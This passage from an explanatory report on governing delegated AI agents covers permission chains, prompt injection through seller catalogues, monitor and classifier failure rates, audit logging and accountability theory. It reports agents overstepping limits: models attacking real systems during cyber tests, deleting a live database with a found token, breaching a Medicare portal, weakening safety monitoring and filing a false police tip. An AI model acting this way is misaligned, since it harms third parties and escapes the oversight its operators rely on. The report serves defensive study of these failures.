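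*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a stricter way to enforce attenuation. The system rejects as malformed any request to pass on more authority than the delegator has, so no policy can approve it. Each time it verifies a permission, it also checks whether any link in the chain has been revoked. If the manager revokes the packaging buyer's authority, the price-search agent's permission also fails at the next check.

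When agents share a budget, the payment system has to count all their purchases towards the same total, because narrowing each agent's permission does not by itself protect the budget. If the packaging buyer authorises five other agents to spend $4,000 each, each has a lower limit than the original $10,000, but together they can spend $20,000.

Tools for checking long chains of delegation are immature. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but not a chain, and that no deployed standard verifies a whole chain. An extension proposed in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to validate the whole chain and ensure that no agent passes on more permission than it has. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing permissions at each step as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not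 a settled consensus.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) examines a design in which several agents share a secret key. A valid code made with the key proves that one of those agents produced a message, but an agent passing along a request could change "search for prices" to "place an order" and still produce a valid code. To detect the change, the receiving service needs the original signature or a signed record of each delegation.

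### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can break a rule through a series of steps that are each permitted. Armesto and Kolb describe a company that lets the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. A system that checks each step separately would miss this violation. They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of steps, the separation of duties and the accumulated risk.

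*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that shares calendar information would disclose more than its user had consented to. The agent could exceed the limit through several actions that were each permitted individually. An agent based on Qwen3-30B did so in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked total disclosure reduced the violations to zero and blocked none of the runs in two harmless control tasks. An agent based on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

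The successful guard keeps track of earlier actions, like the running total in the shop's payment system, and a human approver needs similar information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that highlighting the recipient can help a person notice a transfer to a prohibited account, but does not help them notice a violation that depends on earlier events. The approver must also see those events, which requires a way to reconstruct the chain of actions.

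Some violations cannot be detected even from the complete history of a single run. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is busy but not why. It offers one time slot if the user has an ordinary meeting and another if the user has a confidential job interview, although the same slots are free in both cases. Each offer looks acceptable on its own, but the choice of slot depends on information the assistant had no permission to use.

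Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time cannot detect such a violation without also raising false alarms. They asked nine language models to check the assistant's actions one by one. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked an action in three. When they showed the same models both runs together, eight identified the violation every time and one did so in 17 of 30 trials.

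A company could compare runs in this way or accept some false alarms. It could also prevent the leak by applying least privilege to data and giving the assistant only the free and busy times. But the assistant then couldn't use the reasons someone is busy to do anything helpful, such as moving a less important meeting.

Permitted actions can cause harm even without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case from a competition between several agents in which a deployed monitor missed harm caused through an authorised action. Checking the whole sequence of actions can help only where someone has specified the forbidden result, and a shop is unlikely to think of every such result in advance.

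### Malicious text and legitimate permissions

Agents read text that other people write, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. A seller's catalogue might contain hidden text telling the packaging buyer to order $4,000 of overpriced tape. The seller is on the approved list and the order is within every cap, so the payment system accepts it. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that a system's permissions can formally authorise an action that violates the organisation's intent, and adds that an agent with more authority is more valuable to an attacker.

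One safeguard is to separate the agent that reads untrusted text from the agent that can do damage. Ibrahim and Li describe a planning agent that gives one assistant permission to read a document and another permission to change code. An instruction in the document to publish the code may influence the first assistant, but that assistant has no permission to publish anything. This protection works only if the permission system checks every attempted action.

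It also leaves an indirect route open. The reading assistant could put the malicious instruction in its summary, and the planning agent could then ask the coding assistant to carry it out. Permissions cannot prevent this if the planning agent is allowed to make that request. They can limit the loss, since even a deceived packaging buyer can spend no more than $4,000 with one seller. An attacker would also have to become an approved seller or compromise one.

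Ordinary pressures may lead agents to take unauthorised actions more often than malicious text does. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the agent faced a malicious instruction or an ordinary pressure. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5% with ordinary pressures. These rates apply to the pressures the researchers chose, but they suggest enforced limits are worthwhile even where an attack is unlikely.

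### Limits that remove the benefit

If the packaging buyer must ask about every roll of tape, it saves the manager little work. Armesto and Kolb use the term "overclosure" for an envelope that is too narrow for the policy and the risk, so that an agent refers trivial and reversible actions to a person. Frequent requests can also lead to what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permission without properly reviewing the request.

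Asking the user appears to help. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the surrounding software, the reasoning setting and the type of work. This is still only a correlation, and agents may have asked more often when they were already less likely to overstep. The tests also used a simulated user, which always answered and could not tire of questions as a person might.

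South and colleagues recommend fixed rules for common situations and human approval for rare or sensitive ones. Suppose the packaging buyer places 50 orders a month, 40 of them under $100. If it can place those 40 without approval, the manager has 80% fewer orders to review and can spend more time on the ten larger ones. The shop's unreviewed spending stays below $4,000 a month.

A company needs to measure two kinds of mistake to find out whether an agent's limits are too loose or too tight. Armesto and Kolb propose counting the unauthorised actions an agent takes without asking and the cases it refers to a person when policy allowed it to act. Tracking only the first number would encourage the company to keep tightening the limits. They also suggest measuring how many seconds of human attention each authorised action requires.

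The automatic checks can be fast. Ibrahim and Li tested theirs on artificial models of document-sharing and workplace-messaging systems, the largest with nearly 800,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than seven milliseconds, although some took much longer.

### A closed environment that was open

A limit can also fail because the people relying on it wrongly believe it is in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they went on to attack real systems.

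Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic discovered the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected the activity. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

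The models' judgement did not make up for the missing barrier. At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had received false information about their environment. By September, it had concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped when it realised it had reached a real system, but usually continued when researchers reran parts of the test.

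Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it considers isolation only one of several necessary safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The company now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default, verify the configuration before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real tests begin.

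The company also recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The prohibition still applies if someone leaves the connection open, whereas the claim that there is no access becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the real systems it finds are part of a simulation.

Checking the configuration cannot rule out every failure. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic began its review after that disclosure.

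Before the packaging buyer starts work, the shop can test its limits by submitting an order for $4,001 from one seller, a series of orders that together exceed $10,000, and an order after the permission has expired, and checking that the payment system rejects them. The shop should repeat these tests whenever it gives the agent a new tool, because the tool may offer a way to pay that the old limits do not cover.

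## Watching what an agent does

A payment system that rejects a $4,001 order will still accept a $900 order for boxes that are too small. To catch that mistake, someone has to look at the order itself. The shop can do this before the agent places the order, while the agent is working, or afterwards.

| Kind of monitoring | When it happens | What a person can do | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the action | Refuse it | The manager approves every order above $1,000 |
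| Supervision | While the agent works | Interrupt or redirect the agent | The manager follows the agent's search and stops it when it compares the wrong sizes |
| Audit | After the action | Correct the result, compensate someone or change the agent's limits | An accountant compares the month's orders with what the shop needed |

Approval makes the agent wait for a person, and supervision requires someone to watch it work, but an accountant can audit a sample of orders whenever convenient.

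### How long there is to intervene

Monitoring prevents a harm only if someone detects the problem and responds before the harm becomes irreversible:

detection time + response time < time until the harm is irreversible

The time taken to detect a mistake and the time available to reverse it both start when the agent acts. Suppose an agent that buys a shop's packaging orders 5,000 boxes of the wrong size at 10 a.m. on Monday, and the seller accepts cancellations until the boxes ship at 4 p.m. on Tuesday. The shop has 30 hours to cancel. If the manager reads the order list at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and needs an hour to cancel, 24 hours have passed and the shop loses nothing. A manager who reads the list only on Fridays would find the mistake after the boxes had shipped.

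People can have much less time to intervene when an agent works on software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Such a command can finish in seconds, before anyone reads about it in an activity log, so someone has to stop it before it runs.

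A company can also allow more time before harm becomes irreversible. A backup of the shared server would let it recover what was deleted, and holding refunds until the evening would leave time to stop a bad one. Where either is possible, it may be cheaper than watching the agent more closely.

An audit that comes too late to prevent a mistake can still limit the total loss. If the refund agent wrongly pays five $60 claims a day and the shop cannot recover the money, a daily audit limits the loss to about $300. With an audit every 20 working days, the loss could reach $6,000.

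### Approving every action

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns of approval fatigue, in which users approve requests carelessly. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue. Automation bias is a related problem in which people accept a computer's output even when there is evidence against it. Unlike fatigue, which builds up with the number of requests, automation bias can affect the first one.

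The 93% figure does not show that users are careless. If 93 of every 100 proposed actions are acceptable, a careful reviewer will accept those 93. The figure also comes from ordinary use, where nobody knows how many harmful actions the users approved.

A controlled experiment could measure this. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to see the same ten harmful commands among either 50 or 500 harmless requests. If reviewers with 500 requests caught fewer of the ten, the volume would be the likely cause. To test for automation bias, researchers could attach a confident explanation from the agent to half of the harmful commands and see whether reviewers approved those more often.

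Dykstra argues that organisations designed meetings, sign-offs and audits for the pace of human work, and that agents work fast enough to overwhelm these checks. An employee who is unsure of something will often say so, and the manager then knows where to look. But current AI systems write with nearly the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds for what they say, so their explanations are a poor guide to which requests need attention.

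### Experienced users of Claude Code

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use automatic approval more but also interrupt more often, according to Anthropic's usage data. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

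Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's view, effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same figures less favourably and concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, but many of those turns presumably needed no correction, so the figure is also weak evidence of carelessness.

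Interruptions could also increase without anyone becoming more attentive, because a user who approves each action can stop the agent simply by refusing. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when approval is automatic, and that neither rate ever changes. With automatic approval in 20% of turns, the overall rate is:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

With automatic approval in 40% of turns, it is:

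0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

The 1% and 21% are invented, and the real gap may be much smaller. But with these rates, a change of settings alone would produce the entire increase that Anthropic observed.

The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Interruptions therefore show that someone is present far more often than they show that the person has caught something dangerous.

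The most experienced users may differ from beginners in more than experience. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its results the following February, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They may have been more skilled from the start, and users who had bad experiences may have left. Anthropic adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default setting they never wanted.

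Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is some evidence that people can reduce their involvement without getting worse results. However, these figures don't measure how many harmful actions users let through, so it remains unclear whether experienced users are supervising more effectively or only supervising less.

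Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. These stops let a user who is doing something else give direction at the right time, provided the agent recognises its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

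### Using AI to monitor AI

An AI monitor can check an action before it runs, without the fatigue that a person would feel after reviewing hundreds of requests. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without this check. For riskier actions, the classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. It then reasons at length about the actions it flagged and allows those it classifies as safe. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

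Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One contained real cases of overeagerness, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted.

| Type of error | Quick decision only | With further reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an overeager action (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an attempt to leak data (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

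The extra reasoning removed most of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise approve everything automatically, but arguably worse for those who check each action carefully.

In most of the mistakes that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes. The agent treated this vague request as permission to overwrite the project's history, and the classifier made the same mistake.

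A monitor can make the same mistakes as the agent it watches because the two were trained on similar data, perhaps by the same company, or because they read the same misleading web page. If someone has wrongly told both that they are in a simulation, the monitor may approve an attack on a real system for the same reason the agent attempted it.

A monitor can be much less useful than its test results suggest if it makes the same errors as the agent it watches. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful mistakes, and its monitor misses 5% of harmful actions in a general test. The company using them might expect one action in 2,000 to be harmful and go undetected. But if the monitor shares the agent's misunderstanding in half of the harmful cases and misses all of those, while still missing 5% of the rest, the rate is about one in 190.

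Companies should test monitors on mistakes their agents have made. Anthropic did this with 52 cases, but they come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Mistakes that everyone overlooked are missing from the sample, and the classifier might miss a larger share of those.

Giving the monitor different information from the agent can help. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve something, and malicious text on a web page cannot reach it directly. But the classifier also has less evidence. If the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

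AI monitors can also respond quickly. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier that looks for agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

The main benefit of using a model to review transcripts in audits is scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years.

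A search of this kind can still miss incidents if it leaves out some of the records. Anthropic's original search, which also relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company found these transcripts, which included the fourth incident, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

A monitor is also of little use if the agent can interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

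### Events without a delegation

A complete log of an agent's actions may still leave an auditor unable to tell what the agent did for a particular person. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the packaging buyer to reorder boxes, and the finance manager asks the same agent for a report on spending. That afternoon, the shop's systems record six actions:

1. The agent reads last year's invoices.
2. It reads seller A's catalogue.
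3. It reads the sales forecast.
4. It emails seller A.
5. It creates a spreadsheet.
6. It shares the spreadsheet with seller A.

The spreadsheet contains prices from other sellers, and the shop wants to know which task led the agent to share it. The log records the time and the agent's name for every action, but not the task. Each of the six actions could belong to either manager's task, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign them, and all 64 would have produced the same log.

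*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that an auditor cannot determine from an ordinary log alone which delegation each event belongs to. The log records events and the causal links between them, but different assignments of events to delegations can produce the same log. An auditor can guess from the timing or subject of each action, but such guesses become unreliable when tasks overlap, when the agent retries failed steps or when it passes work to other agents.

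Engineers use a technique called tracing to record which step triggered which, but these causal links are not enough to identify the work done under one delegation. One delegation can produce several unconnected traces. For example, if the packaging buyer starts three separate searches for the purchasing manager, each may have its own trace. A single trace can also include work under more than one delegation.

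Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if an investigator can reconstruct everything done under each delegation without using time windows to guess which actions belong to it. The reconstruction must include actions by any other agents that received part of the task, and it must be possible even when several tasks run at once.

Their design puts a gateway, a piece of software that every request passes through, between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

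1. When the finance manager delegates the report, the gateway creates an identifier for that delegation and links it to the manager's verified identity.
2. Each time the agent uses a tool for the report, the gateway attaches the identifier to the record of that action.
3. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, the gateway creates a new identifier that refers back to the original.
4. The gateway translates each tool's commands into a few common terms, such as read, write, share and invoke, so that an investigator can search all the tools at once.
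5. If the gateway does not know which delegation an action belongs to, it records the delegation as unknown.

The shop could then look up the finance manager's delegation in the gateway's records and see every file the agent read and everything it shared under that delegation. Before accepting an order, a seller could check the agent's authority using the delegation token that South and colleagues propose.

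The guarantee covers attribution but not intent. If seller A had hidden an instruction in its catalogue telling the agent to share the spreadsheet, the gateway would still record the action under whichever delegation the agent was using. Mishra and Sharad's gateway does not need to read the agent's instructions or file contents, so an investigator would have to establish separately whether the agent misunderstood its task, was tricked or did what the manager wanted.

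The records can help reviewers decide where to look. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the last quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches customer records, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read chat channel. Software could flag the pay table and the chat post because the agent moved to new kinds of data and action without new authorisation. The agent may have had a good reason, so the flag only means that someone should check.

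The guarantee also applies only to actions that pass through the gateway. An agent that reaches a website some other way leaves no such record, and Mishra and Sharad assumed in their simulation that the gateway would record only about 80% of actions. The reconstruction of those actions is correct by design, so their tests mainly measured how badly other methods perform.

The overhead appears modest. In a small deployment with about 70,000 events, the extra information took 247 bytes per event, and the added delay was below 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of tool calls. Mishra and Sharad expect both figures to rise in larger systems.

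### A false tip and a breached portal

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed by the people it affects. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

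Anthropic told the police about the submission on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police had not known about it, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms among several kinds of behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact".

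The spam label stopped the tip from reaching the police, which Anthropic's monitoring had not done in time. If the website had forwarded the tip, a warning within a day or two might still have prevented any harm, because the police could have discarded the tip before acting on it. After 81 days, detectives could already have questioned someone or told a victim's family about a new lead.

The second incident was a breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into the Medicare website.

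| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

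*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. The breach took place within about an hour, early in the morning. A faster audit could not have prevented it or undone the agent's reading of non-public files. To prevent it, OpenAI would have needed to block the agent's access or stop the attempt as it happened.

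Speed still mattered after the breach, because anyone else who found the flaw could use it to get in too. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took at least 29 days to tell the agency. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours until the staff's daily check.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company later acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short warning on 12 August, naming the affected page and the date, would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking for the flaw.

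## Making someone answer for what an agent does

Until OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, nobody in the Australian government could question the company about it. OpenAI's own staff could work out from its records what the agent had done, but an internal record does not oblige a company to explain itself or put anything right.

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, an auditor, a manager or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

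If the online shop's refund agent rejects a valid claim, the shop is the actor and the forum might be an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints. Many ombudsmen cannot impose penalties, but they can be very effective at getting people redress. Bovens therefore requires that the actor could face "consequences", which need not be formal sanctions. Bad publicity counts, and so does a forum's power to block a decision. The consequences don't have to happen, but if none are possible, the actor is only volunteering information.

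Publishing the agent's log would not make the shop accountable, because nobody would have to read it and the shop would not have to respond. Accountability also concerns what an actor has already done, so asking customers in advance how the agent should work is consultation rather than accountability. Expecting to be questioned later can still make people more careful.

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose platform serves car rental companies. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task. The agent came from the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When some login credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting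 provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it. Crane was still restoring service thirty hours later, when he described the incident publicly.

People often use accountability, attribution, moral responsibility and liability interchangeably, but each raises a different question about this event.

| Concept | Question | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
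| Attribution | Which agent acted, under whose authority, and with what result? | Cursor's agent, working for PocketOS, deleted the database while doing a task that did not call for it |
| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | Open to dispute: candidates include whoever left the token in the file and whoever designed the agent |
| Accountability | Who must explain the event, to whom, and with what possible consequences? | PocketOS must answer to the rental companies, which could take their business elsewhere |
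| Liability | Who has a legal duty to pay? | This depends on the contracts among the companies and on the law |

The answers can differ even when the facts are clear. If everyone involved had taken reasonable care, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but PocketOS would still owe its customers an explanation. A contract might excuse it from paying them. A supplier could deserve much of the blame without having to answer to the rental companies, which may have no dealings with it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are essential gaps in legal liability for agents, especially for the developers of the models.

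### Why an agent cannot answer for itself

One argument for always having a person or organisation answer for an agent has three premises:

1. Accountability needs a party that consequences can affect.
2. Present AI agents are not such parties.
3. Someone who chose to delegate to the agent is.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens notes that some consider reporting, justification and debate sufficient. By that definition, an agent that justified its refund decisions and answered questions might itself be accountable, but a customer wrongly refused $60 would get only an explanation. A definition that requires consequences is more useful for deciding what to delegate, because consequences can provide redress and give someone a reason to prevent the next mistake.

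The second premise, that consequences cannot affect an agent, is less obvious. A shop can switch an agent off or take away its access to payments, and a developer can retrain it. But people have to decide on these measures and pay for them, so they depend on the shop or the developer having a reason to act. The agent also has no money with which to compensate anyone. A company has no feelings either, but consequences can affect it because it has assets and people who stand to lose them. The premise would be weaker if the law one day let agents own money and be sued.

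The third premise is the hardest to apply. At a large shop, a manager may choose the supplier, an engineer may set the permissions, and the supplier may later change the model. A clerk may then have to use the agent. The manager, engineer and supplier each made a choice, but none of them chose to pay the wrong customer. The shop as an organisation can reasonably answer for all the decisions its staff made on its behalf, but the argument does not establish that any one employee should. A forum may also be unable to reach a delegator who runs an agent anonymously from another country.

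### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither could have foreseen, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm it causes. Many current agents do not retrain themselves as they work, but the argument can still apply, because nobody can predict everything an agent will do with the messages, files and web pages it reads.

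One reply is that human decisions lie behind whatever the agent does. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) distinguish two senses of "autonomous". Engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while Kant used it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. If an agent deletes a live system, people set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Blaming the agent's autonomy distracts from those choices.

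This reply identifies people who contributed to the harm, but Matthias argued that contributors may lack the control and foresight that blame requires. Medsker and Virmani accept that there is a practical problem, because many people influence an agent but no one controls the whole process, agents can act faster than people can intervene, and existing laws and ethical norms do not fit agents well.

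Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), replies that responsibility takes several forms, each with its own function in society. He argues that AI creates no gap in culpability, or blameworthiness, but does create gaps in accountability and in "active responsibility", which concerns preventing harm.

Organisations can close part of the accountability gap by agreement. A shop can promise to correct every mistaken refund decision within two days, whether or not anyone was careless. The customer then has somewhere to complain and a remedy, even if people never agree on who was to blame. Accountability without fault suits a shop that profits from the agent and can spread the cost of errors over thousands of sales. It is much harsher on a clerk who could lose a job over a mistake nobody could have predicted.

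Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegating to an agent turns into losing control of it. A company that has lost control of an agent can no longer correct the agent's behaviour, but it can still answer for having deployed it.

### Dishonesty without asking for it

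Blame is easier to assign when a principal tells an agent to do something wrong, but people can also get dishonest results indirectly. In the experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), people who had an incentive to cheat gave machine agents instructions for tasks. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people sought more cheating when they could bring it about without telling the machine what to do, either through supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples, or by setting a broad goal. The result held whether people chose to delegate or had to.

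A manager at the shop could do something similar by giving the refund agent the goal of reducing costs. If the agent starts rejecting valid claims, the manager can benefit and truthfully say that nobody told it to. A forum that examined only the manager's explicit instructions would find nothing wrong, so it would also need to ask what goal the agent had, what examples it learned from and whether anyone looked into the sudden fall in refunds.

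Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to large language models. People did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Adding a prohibition specific to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A clerk who refuses to reject valid claims protects the shop somewhat from a dishonest manager, and the shop may lose that protection when it replaces the clerk with an agent. These findings make it more important that someone can question the manager, although measuring how much the prospect of being questioned reduces cheating would take a different experiment.

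### Naming a person

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that 21 of the 29 respondents (72%) agreed, five of them strongly, while five disagreed and three were neutral. Chesterman, a panellist, warned that saying agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility.

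Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous decision makers was wrong for high-stakes decisions but might be fine elsewhere. The wording may explain some of the disagreement, since someone who sets a spending limit for an agent assumes that it makes decisions without assuming that it deserves blame. The vote records what a small panel expects and is not evidence that particular governance schemes have failed.

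More companies will face this question if they give AI as much authority as they expect to. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a global survey in which 10% of organisations said they had handed decision-making powers to AI. Respondents expected the share to reach 35% in three years.

The article about the panel recommended naming a human accountable for every decision. It also recommended governing the whole system, so that the developers and the company that deploys the agent share responsibility. According to SmarterArticles, these recommendations are in tension because a company can put a name on a form far more easily than it can get several organisations to share responsibility.

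The main objection to naming a person to answer for an agent is that the person may have had little control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

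In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, a post on bobmorris.biz, says blame could fall on the safety driver, the engineers, Uber's leadership or the regulators who had allowed the testing. The driver was the easiest to connect with the death, but had not designed the software or approved the tests. The post recommends that leaders build shared narratives instead of assigning blame. That could prevent one person from being made a scapegoat, but the victim's family would still need to know who would answer their questions.

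### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used at work. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers showed how they used the systems.

The doctors used AI to suggest diagnoses or flag anomalies, but they made the final decision and answered for it. In finance, automated systems approved or denied loans, and bank employees had to explain the results to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. The researchers call these employees "explainers-of-record".

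These employees often lacked the information to give a useful answer. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and the other denied, and could only apologize. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had overlooked those circumstances, but they had little chance to add that information or change the decision.

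In the management group, workers could sometimes reject the system's recommendation, but doing so was difficult. A recruiting director said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". An employee in that position has the formal power to stop a decision but a good reason not to use it. If the recommendation turns out to be wrong, the company can still point out that a human accepted it.

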